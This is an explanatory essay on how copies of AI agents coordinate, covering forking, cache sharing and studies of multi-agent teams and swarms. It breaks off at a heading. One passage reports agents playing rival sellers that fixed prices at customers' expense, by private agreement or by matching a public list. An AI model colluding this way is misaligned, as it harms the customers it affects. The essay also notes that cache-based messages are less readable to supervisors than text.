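The argument began with emulations, hypothetical programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's job. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how a company could save an emulation's state when it was rested and well informed, make a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman called a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members accept being copied and deleted in this way for the sake of shared aims, and thought such groups could come to dominate an unregulated market.

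Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, extended the argument to AI designed from scratch. Two years later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described collective superintelligence, which *Collective superintelligence* defines as a system of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of his chapter, Bostrom thought such a system would be especially good at tasks that divide into parts, and that adding members or organizing them better could improve it.

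The economist Robin Hanson criticized Shulman's paper in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, but he took the idea of copied workers seriously. His book *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) applies standard economics to a society of emulations.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, noted in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023) that thousands of identical digital agents can study different data and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes in their connections. Existing systems already did this, whereas the writers discussed above were describing minds that nobody could yet build.

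The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel combined these ideas in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), where he imagines a Google run by copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" sends out specialized copies and reabsorbs what they learn. Patel was writing about future AI that can do almost anything a person can, and he was only 25 per cent sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

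### Hiring and ramp-up

A human worker takes two or three decades to raise and educate, and Sotala cites an estimate that raising an American child to eighteen costs between $216,000 and $252,000. A company trains an AI model once. Training produces the model's weights, a long list of numbers that determine how it responds, and every copy uses the same weights. The firms in Garicano's model save on teaching by reserving rare skills for a few experts, but a firm with copies pays to teach a skill once and every copy has it. Each copy still needs computing power to run, so the firm saves the cost of hiring but still pays something like a wage.

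An agent's weights contain only what it learned in training. What it learns while working on a project is in its context, the text available to it, including its instructions, notes and messages. A new copy would first have to learn about the project, unless the programmer also copies the context, which is called forking.

A model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a key, which is used to determine how relevant the token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The software stores these keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Forking means starting several copies from the same cache, after which each continues separately.

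Forking is already in use. Companies that run language models reuse a cache when many requests begin with the same text. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes agents that start new copies of themselves, give them subtasks and recombine the results. Shulman had proposed nearly the same procedure for emulations, with a snapshot taken once the original had learned what the job required.

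Brooks's invented project, in which a manager added two newcomers to three programmers, shows how much time this could save. Counting only the delay from training, the five finished after 4.4 months. If the manager had been able to copy two of the veterans instead, the team would have finished after 3.8 months, meeting the four-month deadline. But if testing and re-dividing the work had still taken 3 person-months, the team with copies would also have needed 4.4 months and missed it.

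A copied veteran would also know only that veteran's part of the program. Hanson and Patel both imagine copying whole teams that have worked well, so that the members would already know who does what.

The savings shrink as the copies work separately, because each learns things the others don't know. Suppose an agent has read 100,000 tokens of project documents and the job needs twenty copies. If each copy had to read the documents separately, they would process 2 million tokens, so forking saves 1.9 million. Each copy then writes 10,000 tokens of work. If every copy reads the other nineteen's work, that adds 3.8 million tokens of reading, twice what forking saved. Summaries of 500 tokens would cut that to 190,000 but would lose details, as the summaries of the manager's forty reports did.

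Deleting copies also loses what they learned. In Hanson's imagined economy, most work is done by "spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire by its close. Using spurs cuts a firm's costs by a factor of two or three, but its workers lose the chance to learn from their tasks. An AI agent's context likewise disappears unless somebody saves its notes.

### Learning separately

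Hinton's mechanism would let copies pool their experience without reading about it. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change every weight to fit that data better. All the copies then make the same change:

New weight = old weight + average of the changes the copies propose

If four copies compute changes of +0.04, 0, +0.02 and −0.02 to the same weight, all four raise the weight by the average, 0.01. They remain identical, and each has learned something from the other copies' data.

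CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits by averaging their weights. In its summary of a 2025 talk, the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page puts the advantage over people at "millions of times". These figures describe how much the copies transmit, which can be far more than they have learned. If one copy has learned only that a supplier is late, it could tell the others just as much in a sentence. Averaging is more useful for skills that nobody can put into words.

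Developers routinely use this method to train large models on many processors at once. It works because the copies start with the same weights and combine small changes often. Variants that have trained separately for a long time may not merge well. Suppose a toy model multiplies two weights, and the right answer is 6. One variant has learned the weights 1 and 6, and another 6 and 1. Both give the right answer, but averaging their weights produces 3.5 and 3.5, so the merged model answers 12.25. If the variants had stayed closer together, with weights of 2 and 3 in one and 2.1 and 2.86 in the other, the merged model would have answered about 6.01.

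Hanson made a similar objection to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*. When copies adapt to different jobs, it may be hard to combine everything they have learned in one mind, and the copy that is best on average may be much worse at each job than that job's specialist. A firm that keeps returning to a single saved version might therefore innovate less.

A simpler method is to collect records of what many agents have done, train one model on the best records, and replace all the copies with that model. *What fully automated firms will look like* compares its mega-Sundar to Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. This method avoids merging variants, but what one copy learns reaches the others only with the next update, and training on new tasks can weaken old skills. A central AI that continually absorbs everything its copies learn at work is still conjecture.

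### Misunderstanding and slow speech

People often misunderstand one another because they attach different ideas to the same words. Sotala expected copies to have less of this trouble because their concepts would be very similar. But a copy may still lack the context it needs to understand a message. If an agent writes "use the second method" to a copy that has never seen the list of methods, the copy will understand the words but not know which method is meant. People have the same difficulty with notes they wrote to themselves a month earlier.

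Text is also slow, because the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. Researchers have been testing ways for agents to hand over their KV caches (their stored keys and values) instead. *Agent Primitives* (2026) explains that this can work because a model produces its next token from the stored keys and values and doesn't need the original words. At each layer, the software joins the sender's cache to the cache of the receiver's instructions and renumbers the positions so the two form one sequence. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, the receiver can then carry on as if it had read the sender's context itself.

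Copies have an advantage here because different models need a translator between them. The experiments in *Agent Primitives* use only agents that run the same model, since the numbers would not mean the same thing in a different model. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trained a translator that was on average 2.5 times as fast as exchanging text and about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate. But it required both models to have the same text in view, which agents working on different parts of a job do not. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, designed a much smaller translator that sends a summary of what the receiver lacks. In early experiments with differing contexts, it was 8.5 times as fast as text.

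These methods work in the laboratory, but they do not support Patel's suggestion of "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". When a cache comes from ordinary text, a copy with the same weights could rebuild it by reading that text. Sending the cache therefore saves computation but adds no information. It improves on a normal message mainly because the sender passes on everything it has read, and not just a few sentences about it. (Some systems also let agents reason without writing any words, and the cache can then hold steps that appear in no text.)

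If agents pass on their entire caches, Simon's problem of scarce attention returns. An agent that received caches from ten other agents, each covering 10,000 tokens of context, would have 100,000 more tokens to search for whatever mattered. Each cache would also fill about 3.3 gigabytes, compared with some 40 kilobytes for the text, if the model had 80 layers and stored 2,048 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each.

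Researchers have responded by sending less of the cache. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method by Li and colleagues that keeps only 10 to 20 per cent of the positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends a single layer. Both methods require choosing what to leave out, as writing a summary does. In a footnote to his essay, Patel suggests that having to put a message into separate tokens may be useful because it forces the sender to turn information into insight. Another advantage of text is that the people supervising the agents can read it.

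### Conflicting interests

Some coordination overhead arises because members of a group want different things. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people struggle to obtain benefits that everyone shares. Suppose one member of a thousand-person group can do $100 worth of work that brings every member $1. The group gains $1,000, but the person who does the work loses $99, so a selfish member leaves it to somebody else. Copies that cared only about the total would all do the work, and nobody would have to monitor them.

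To cooperate better than people do, copies have to share a goal that doesn't depend on which of them benefits, and copying alone doesn't produce such a goal. If a selfish person were emulated and copied, each copy would want money for itself. Sotala accepts that emulations might cooperate no better than people do now.

Shulman proposed testing a saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, copying it, and deleting each copy before experience could change its values. This would lose some of what the copies had learned. Hanson doubted in *Shulman On Superorgs* that the gain would be worth it, since contracts and property rights already let people with different values work together with fairly little overhead. He added that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". The Milwaukee officials who argued about playgrounds, for example, agreed on the programme's purpose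 but could not agree on its budget.

Copies of today's AI agents share their training but often have different instructions. If a company tells one copy to cut the cost of running a website and another to keep the site fast, they will disagree about how many servers to rent. Someone has to decide between them or give both the same overall goal.

Shared loyalties can also cause trouble. Hanson expected copies of the same person to favour one another so strongly that firms would need strict rules against nepotism. Patel thought conflicts of interest would disappear among the copies inside a firm but worsen between the firm and its shareholders, because the AI managers would know everything while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

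### The manager's span

A human chief executive cannot read everything that 200,000 employees produce. *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a Google in which copies of an AI chief executive, Sundar, replace the 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed change to the code and answer every customer. Because every copy would want what the chief executive wants, orders would be distorted less as they passed down the firm, and a copy of the chief executive would be available wherever a decision was needed.

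However, copying a manager does not put all the information in one place. If the manager with forty reports and ten hours to read them made three copies of herself, each of the four could read ten reports in full. But about three times in four, the two mentions of the late supplier would go to different readers. No reader would then know about both unless they told one another even about delays that looked unimportant.

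A single AI might do better. If an hour's reading is about 20,000 tokens, the forty reports contain 800,000, and some current models can take in a million at once. Such a model could read both mentions together, though it might still fail to connect them. This advantage comes from the model's larger reading capacity rather than from having copies. Four hundred reports would exceed that capacity, so somebody would have to divide the reading again.

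A faster manager can also direct more workers, but only if he speeds up more than they do. Hanson expected emulated managers to run fast and direct more subordinates. The expert who could support 32 workers could support 320 if he ran ten times as fast. If the workers also ran ten times as fast, they would bring him problems ten times as often, and he could again support only 32.

### Dividing the work and waiting for it

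Copying an AI does not organize the copies, so even identical ones need somebody to decide which of them does what. Evans and colleagues argue that large groups of agents will need roles, rules and organized disagreement, much as a courtroom needs a judge, lawyers and a jury no matter who fills those positions. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents coordinate through market-like rules, and suggests that such rules can make a group more capable without stronger individual models.

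If coordination becomes easier, firms may also do more of it. Hanson predicted that firms of emulations would be larger than today's, have narrower jobs, and put more effort into coordination. Total overhead could then remain high, but the firms would benefit more from the coordination.

Steps that must be done in sequence limit copies just as they limit people. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which a thousand workers finish a task only 19.6 times as fast as one worker if 95 per cent of it can be done in parallel. Running each copy ten times as fast would raise that to 196, because the sequential steps would also take less time. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person working ten times as fast would look up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a bit faster than one. Neither speed nor copying helps when the next step has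 to wait for something outside the computer, such as a chemical reaction or a customer's reply.

The table compares a group of copies with a group of equally capable people. "Task" includes everything that would slow down any group of limited minds.

| Source of overhead | Where it comes from | What copying does |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and basic training | Human minds | Removes it, though each copy costs money to run |
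| Ramp-up on a project | Human minds | Removes most of it if the copies fork from an informed agent |
| Passing on skills learned at work | Human minds | Reduces it, with delays and imperfect merging |
| Selfishness and rivalry | Human minds | Reduces it if the copies share a goal |
| Conflicting instructions | Task | Leaves it |
| Different meanings for the same words | Human minds | Reduces it |
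| Not knowing what others have just seen | Task | Leaves it |
| Slow speech and reading | Human minds | Reduces it if copies can exchange caches |
| A manager's limited span | Both | Reduces it, but leaves the need to connect what different managers know |
| Dividing and re-dividing work | Task | Leaves it |
| Waiting for an earlier step | Task | Leaves it |
| Combining results and repairing conflicts | Task | Leaves it |

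## When does adding AI agents to a task help?

Adding AI agents speeds up a job whose parts are mostly independent. It can also help with a hard problem that nobody has divided up, if each agent has time to explore and can measure whether a new attempt is better than the last. A team usually does worse than one agent when each step depends on the one before, or when the agents share a budget that was barely enough for one.

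Three controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 support this answer, and a fourth extends it to teams of a hundred. Nearly all the teams consisted of copies of one model, so they had no newcomers to train and no careers to compete over, but they still had plenty of coordination overhead.

### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents small programming jobs: writing a library of mathematical functions, analysing simulated data, or drawing a picture in code. Each job had twenty subtasks, each with its own test. In the version that was easiest to divide, eighteen subtasks were independent. In the middle version, ten were independent and ten formed a chain. In the hardest to divide, sixteen depended on one another. All the agents in a team ran the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

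In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks to agents in advance. In the second, the agents chose their own subtasks and exchanged messages about who was doing what. The preprint of March 2026 gives these medians:

| | Work assigned in advance | Agents chose their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Average agent's wait for the slowest one, per round | 2.64 s | 1.42 s |

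If a lone agent took an hour, a team with these speedups would take 44 minutes when its work was assigned and 68 minutes when it organized itself.

Under Amdahl's law, five agents can speed up the most divisible jobs by a factor of at most 3.6, the middle ones by 1.7 and the least divisible by 1.2. Teams with assigned work did best on the most divisible jobs and gained almost nothing on the least divisible. On the most divisible jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini teams fell short of the limit, while Claude teams came too close to it for the researchers to detect a difference.

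The self-organizing teams lost much of their time to conflicts. Agents edited the same file at once, and one erased the other's work without either noticing. They also rewrote files that teammates had already finished, or started subtasks before the ones those subtasks depended on. These teams also spent more rounds exchanging messages without completing anything.

Two features of the design probably widened the gap. The researchers had written the subtasks, so they knew every dependency and divided the work before timing began. A manager on a real project would need time to discover the dependencies. Programmers also normally use version-control software, which catches conflicting edits, although someone still has to resolve them.

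### One budget, five arrangements

A team can finish sooner simply because more computers are running. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to remove that advantage by giving a team and a lone agent the same maximum budget. They measured how many tasks each solved, not how quickly. They tested four kinds of team, usually with three or four agents:

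- Separate agents work without any contact, and the software joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a decentralized team, the agents debate with one another until they agree.
- In a centralized team, a lead agent divides the task, hands out the parts and reviews the results.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its workers can also talk to each other.

This table shows the average percentage of tasks solved on five of the six benchmarks in the revised study:

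| Benchmark | Lone agent | Separate agents | Decentralized team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial research) | 35 | 55 | 61 | 63 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts on the web) | 32 | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52 | 44 | 49 | 51 |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57 | 17 | 33 | 28 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 63 | 56 | 66 | 62 |

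The financial tasks were easy to divide. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the company's filings, and a third could assess the merger's effect on the company's operations. Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a summary of the study, reports a relative gain of 81 per cent. In absolute terms, the success rate rose by 28 percentage points.

The Minecraft tasks could not usefully be split among agents. A lone agent made a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to do the crafting. Giving the first two jobs to separate agents was pointless, since looking up a recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The messages between agents also used up budget the team needed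 for the task.

### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues also concluded that extra agents are unlikely to help once a lone agent solves more than about 45 per cent of a set of tasks. A strong agent leaves less for a team to add, while the team still has to coordinate. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), the final version of the study, reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in fifteen of sixteen test cases (94 per cent), each a combination of a model and a benchmark. Each case had only twenty tasks, so one extra solved task moved a score by five percentage points.

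The averages fit the rule less well. On Workbench, a lone agent solved 63 per cent of tasks, well above the threshold, yet decentralized teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a lone agent solved 34 per cent, below the threshold, but centralized teams solved 28 per cent. PlanCraft doesn't help to test the rule, because its tasks were sequential and the lone agent's score was above the threshold, and either could explain why teams failed.

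The statistics behind the number are also weak. Kim and colleagues calculated the threshold by dividing the estimated effect of adding agents by an estimate of how far that effect shrinks as a lone agent's score rises. The first estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The second became only a tentative pattern once they accounted for how results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. The finding that teams score higher on tasks where a lone agent scores higher did hold up after this correction, but it is unsurprising and doesn't show that teams stop helping.

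The researchers made stronger claims in the first version of the study, which covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. Their formula accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in scores, but only 37 per cent when they extended the study to 260 configurations on six benchmarks. They first presented the formula as a way to predict performance in new fields, but in the later version they say that this is difficult when a benchmark differs much from the others. The penalty for using teams on tasks with many tools also shrank to less than a third of its original size.

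In the first version, Kim and colleagues also warned that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure measures extra work in the records of the runs, not wrong answers. Lone agents failed 53 per cent of their tasks and separate agents failed 63 per cent, or 1.2 times as many. Kim and colleagues now call the 45 per cent threshold a "practical selection rule" and not a universal principle, which seems about right.

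### Passing on discoveries

The main reason to form a team in these two studies was to divide the work. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested whether agents can help one another on a problem they haven't divided. Each agent on a team worked on the whole problem and posted its findings, including failures, to a shared log. The agents had instructions to start with different approaches, adopt a teammate's approach only if it had clearly scored better, and then keep some variation of their own.

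Park and colleagues tested mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of computer games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. They used the 25 public games, each with six to ten levels, and ran everything on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They compared teams with the same number of agents working separately, and counted a game as solved if any agent finished it.

| Agents | Games solved by a team | Games solved by separate agents | Separate agents needed to match the team |
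|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 13 |
| 5 | 8.0% | 2.2% | 33 |

According to the paper's summary, a team of *k* agents matches 4*k* separate ones. That is roughly right for three agents, but a team of five matched 6.6 times as many separate agents, so the advantage grew with team size.

That growth depends on very few games. Teams of five solved only four of the 25, and two of those account for nearly nine tenths of their lead over five separate agents. One is LP85, which teams solved in 65 per cent of attempts and none of the 64 lone agents solved. On two others, one lone agent in 64 succeeded, and the figure of 33 depends heavily on those two successes. If two lone agents had solved each of these games, about 21 separate agents would have matched the team, and if none had, no number of separate agents would have matched it. The finding that teams did better is therefore much firmer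 than the multiplier.

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model of a problem that needs several advances in a row:

Time for separate agents = the smallest of the agents' totals

Time for a team = the sum of the fastest times at each stage

Suppose one agent would need 2, 7 and 3 hours to make three advances, and another would need 6, 1 and 4. Working separately, the faster one finishes after 11 hours. If each shares an advance as soon as it makes one, they finish after 6 hours (2 + 1 + 3). This assumes passing on an advance takes no time and the agents keep searching in different directions afterwards.

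This happened in another of their tests, where the task was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent in a team of three proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its own version ran slowly and barely raised the score. A second agent reimplemented the idea from the message alone and made it fast enough for a much more thorough search. A third then also counted contact with the walls of the rectangle. The team filled 94.5 per cent of the area on average, compared with 88.3 per cent for the best of 60 lone agents and 89.4 per cent for the best published result.

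In a third test, a team of four agents had 96 hours to build the smallest program that could recognize handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The team's program was 1,957 bytes. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, and the best from four agents working separately was 3,160 bytes.

### When the advantage disappeared

Teams did worse than separate agents when budgets were small. On ARC-AGI-3, they trailed until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens. On two of the games, Park and colleagues also cut each team member's allowance of moves to a fifth, so that five agents shared the total one agent normally gets. The team then did worse than a single agent. When each member had the normal allowance, the team did much better than a single agent with five times that allowance.

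The advantage also disappeared on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the official tests run only after the agents have finished. Without a reliable score along the way, agents can't tell which discoveries are worth passing on. Pairs that worked together solved 60.7 per cent of the 89 tasks, compared with 62.4 per cent when two agents worked separately and a task counted as solved if either succeeded. The gap is only about one and a half tasks, and the separate agents had two chances to pass while the pair handed in one joint result.

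### One large team or several small ones

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran up to a hundred copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for twelve hours each. Their twelve tasks ranged from formal proofs to faster code for graphics chips, and all had an automatic scorer. Ten separate teams of ten beat a hundred lone agents on ten of the tasks. On the four tasks where the researchers also tried a single team of a hundred, the ten small teams beat it by 8 to 30 per cent. On two of these, the large team did worse than the best of a hundred agents that never communicated.

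When only the best result counts, it helps to have both good attempts and many of them. If scores follow a bell curve, then:

Expected best score = average score + standard deviation × *a*

The number *a* depends on how many attempts there are. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. On a task that involved sorting the points of a network into classes, the formula gives:

| | Average | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best |
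|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92.1 |

A team of a hundred makes only one attempt, so its expected score is its average. To beat the ten small teams on this task, it would have to average more than 92. The formula is only a rough guide, because many of the real scores did not follow a bell curve. For nine of the twelve tasks, it correctly predicted whether small teams would beat lone agents.

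Two agents working together can also do better than one working alone for twice as long. On the same task, doubling one agent's session from six hours to twelve raised its average score by 0.7 points. Adding a second agent for six hours instead, and letting the two communicate, raised the average by 5.4 points.

Average scores also fell on all four tasks when Wang and colleagues went from 64 agents to 100. They ran each of these sizes only one to five times, and the software may have caused part of the drop, because the forum's index in the largest teams listed only new and unread posts. Smaller experiments found similar peaks, though the best team size varied with the model and task. *MECoBench* (2026) tested one to five agents in simulated physical surroundings with a fixed number of steps, and performance generally rose, levelled off and then fell as teams grew. When Kim and colleagues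 tried up to nine agents, teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while decentralized teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

### Who should assign the work?

These studies seem to disagree about whether managers help. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams did better with assigned work. Kim and colleagues found that a lead agent worked best for financial research, but that debate worked better for web searches and office tasks. Across all their benchmarks, the two arrangements solved almost the same share of the tasks, 46 and 48 per cent. Wang and colleagues tried a lead agent on three tasks, and those teams did worse than both leaderless teams and agents working alone.

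The results are consistent if a manager is more useful when there are parts to assign and clashes to prevent. The twenty coding subtasks had known boundaries, and the agents wrote to shared files, so a good assignment prevented clashes. In Wang and colleagues' teams, each agent worked on the whole problem in its own workspace, so there were no parts to assign and agents could not overwrite one another's work. The lead agent mainly slowed the sharing of discoveries. It managed only nine workers, but they could not contact one another and had to wait for it to pass on every discovery.

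Fixed assignments have another drawback, shown in the last row of the first table. When one agent was slow, often because the company running the model took longer to respond, the others could not take over its work. Agents that chose their own subtasks could take over for a slow agent, so they waited about half as long.

A strong lead may also matter less than strong workers. In a smaller experiment on web searches, Kim and colleagues mixed more and less capable models from the same company. For all three companies tested, centralized teams did better with a weak lead and strong workers than the other way round.

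### What a team costs in tokens

A team of agents can finish sooner than a lone agent but use too many extra tokens to be worthwhile. On the jobs hardest to divide, Mieczkowski and colleagues found that teams with assigned work used 5.83 times as many tokens as a lone agent, on average, and were 1.13 times as fast. If the lone agent needed an hour and a million tokens, the team would save about seven minutes and use nearly five million more tokens. When agents organized themselves, token use rose with team size but speed did not.

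Kim and colleagues calculated that a lone agent achieved 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens as a centralized team, and five times as many as a hybrid one. The success rates were nearly equal, so although they describe the token budgets as matched, the teams must have used far more of their budgets than the lone agent did.

On harder problems, a team can use fewer tokens per solved problem than separate agents. Park and colleagues found that teams of five used nearly twice as many tokens as five separate agents but solved 3.6 times as many games, so they used roughly half as many tokens per solved game. Matching the team's results would have taken 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens as the team used.

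A buyer can also compare a team of cheap agents with one expensive agent. Ten copies of Wang and colleagues' small model cost about as much to run as one or two copies of GPT-5.6-sol, a far more capable model from OpenAI. Teams of the small model that cost as much as five GPT-5.6-sol agents got a better top score on four of eight tasks.

### Why the results differ

The four studies compare teams with different things, and they also treat the budget differently:

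| Study | What the team had to beat | Total budget as the team grows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mieczkowski and colleagues | One agent | Grows | Finishing sooner |
| Kim and colleagues | One agent | Stays the same | Share of tasks solved |
| Park and colleagues | The best of as many separate agents | Grows | Share of games solved, or best score |
| Wang and colleagues | The best of as many separate agents | Grows | Best score |

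Separate agents do very badly in Kim and colleagues' table but are competitive in the last two studies, largely because the researchers used their answers differently. Kim and colleagues combined all the answers, including the mistakes, while the other two studies used a scorer to pick the best one. A company that wants a marketing plan has no such scorer, so it can't count on the gains that Park's and Wang's groups measured.

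Token budgets explain much of the rest. Kim and colleagues' runs averaged 4,800 tokens each, and they concluded that each agent's share becomes too small beyond three or four agents. Park and colleagues' teams drew level only when each agent had about eighty times as many tokens as Kim and colleagues used in a whole run. The tasks differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Kim and colleagues tested teams on budgets at which Park and colleagues would also expect them to fail.

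Newer models may change all these numbers. The most recent models in the 260 configurations behind Kim and colleagues' main results were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and the researchers checked their formula against newer models only on web searches. Park and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 for the games partly because newer models such as GPT-6 Astra now solve them easily, which leaves a team almost no room to do better. When Wang and colleagues repeated some of their tests with a stronger model, teams gained little on the tasks that were easy for it but still clearly did better on the hard ones. As models improve, teams will probably be worth using only on increasingly hard tasks.

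Better models may also work together better. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes experiments in which leading coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job. Diyi Yang, the senior researcher, blames a lack of social intelligence, not a lack of coding skill. If Yang is right, some of the overhead in these experiments comes from models that have not yet learned to work together, rather than from human minds or the structure of the work. Training could reduce that part, but it would not help three agents make a Minecraft wall faster than one.

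## What goes wrong when the members of a team think alike?

People who think alike tend to overlook the same things, have the same first idea and talk mostly about what they all already know. Copies of an AI are an extreme case. They understand one another's messages easily because they share their training, but for the same reason a second copy may repeat the first one's mistake instead of catching it.

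### What a second opinion is worth

The earlier calculation for the manager's two assistants, who each overlook one important item in ten, assumed that their oversights were independent. If they aren't, the number of items both miss depends on the correlation between the oversights, *φ*. It is 0 if knowing what one assistant missed tells her nothing about the other, and 1 if they always miss the same items. If each misses a share *p* of the items:

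Share that both miss = *p*<sup>2</sup> + *φp*(1 − *p*)

If two assistants each miss ten items in a hundred and their errors are independent, they both miss the same item about once in a hundred. With a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, they both miss nearly five in a hundred, and with a correlation of 1 they both miss ten, as many as one assistant would miss alone.

Correlation also limits what a vote gains from extra voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli marked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. A formula from survey statistics converts *k* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

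Independent votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes:

| Judges | Worth if *φ* = 0 | Worth if *φ* = 0.1 | Worth if *φ* = 0.391 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2.6 |

The majority verdict of the nine models was right on 72.0 per cent of the pairs, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of these verdicts may not be mistakes, because people disagreed about many of the pairs and the models may have shared a defensible minority reading. But Kohli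 got a similar figure, 2.0 votes, when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

These were nine different models, and copies of one model would presumably be worth even less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or base architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a panel of better judges may make fewer mistakes but be less likely to catch those that remain.

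### Eighteen agents and one name

Copies also make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes thirty agents that ran on the same model and started building a game at the same moment. Each had to name a branch, its own line of work within the shared code, and eighteen picked "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where the agents could choose any subject, several of them, in several runs, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was told to make something impressive, and more than half of the agents built either a program that draws images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Those with similar projects ran into the same problems, even though they could have warned one another.

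A duplicate name is a minor nuisance, but identical choices do more damage when they use up something scarce. In another experiment, the agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a place up to thirty times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

People in the same position would probably spread out more without anyone arranging it, because they know and want different things. Anthropic expects this too, but did not run the same tests on people. Copies of an AI need a rule, such as numbering the agents and having the seventh agent take the seventh task. The rule adds very little overhead, but someone has to foresee that the copies might otherwise choose the same task.

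Team members who think alike sometimes coordinate too easily. In an Anthropic experiment, agents playing rival sellers coordinated their prices at their customers' expense. With a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

### More agents, fewer merged changes

For its largest test of teamwork, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend twelve hours building a text-based open-world fantasy game. It repeated the test with five of its Claude models. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into the common version of the program, and Anthropic recorded what share of these the agents had merged by the end. It also measured code sharing, which is how much of the files an agent worked on was written by other agents. This was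 an average across those files, with the most weight on the ones the agent mostly wrote itself.

The share of pull requests that were merged fell as the swarms grew, steeply for the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Swarms of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, and closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but the typical agent hardly touched any file that another agent had written. Only Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, both shared files and merged most of its changes.

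Keeping to your own files is sensible if the program divides cleanly, as Simon's nearly decomposable systems do. It also avoids the trouble human developers have when they edit one another's code. But a game may be poor if nobody fits its parts together, and all the swarms produced bad games, with baffling controls and a pace no person could follow. Naming one agent as chief executive or assigning roles made little difference. The merged share therefore measures how smoothly the agents worked side by side, but not the quality of what they made.

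Thinking alike can explain only part of these conflicts. Copies that all start with the same feature will conflict, but so will agents with different plans that involve the same file.

### Forty-five agents looking for flaws

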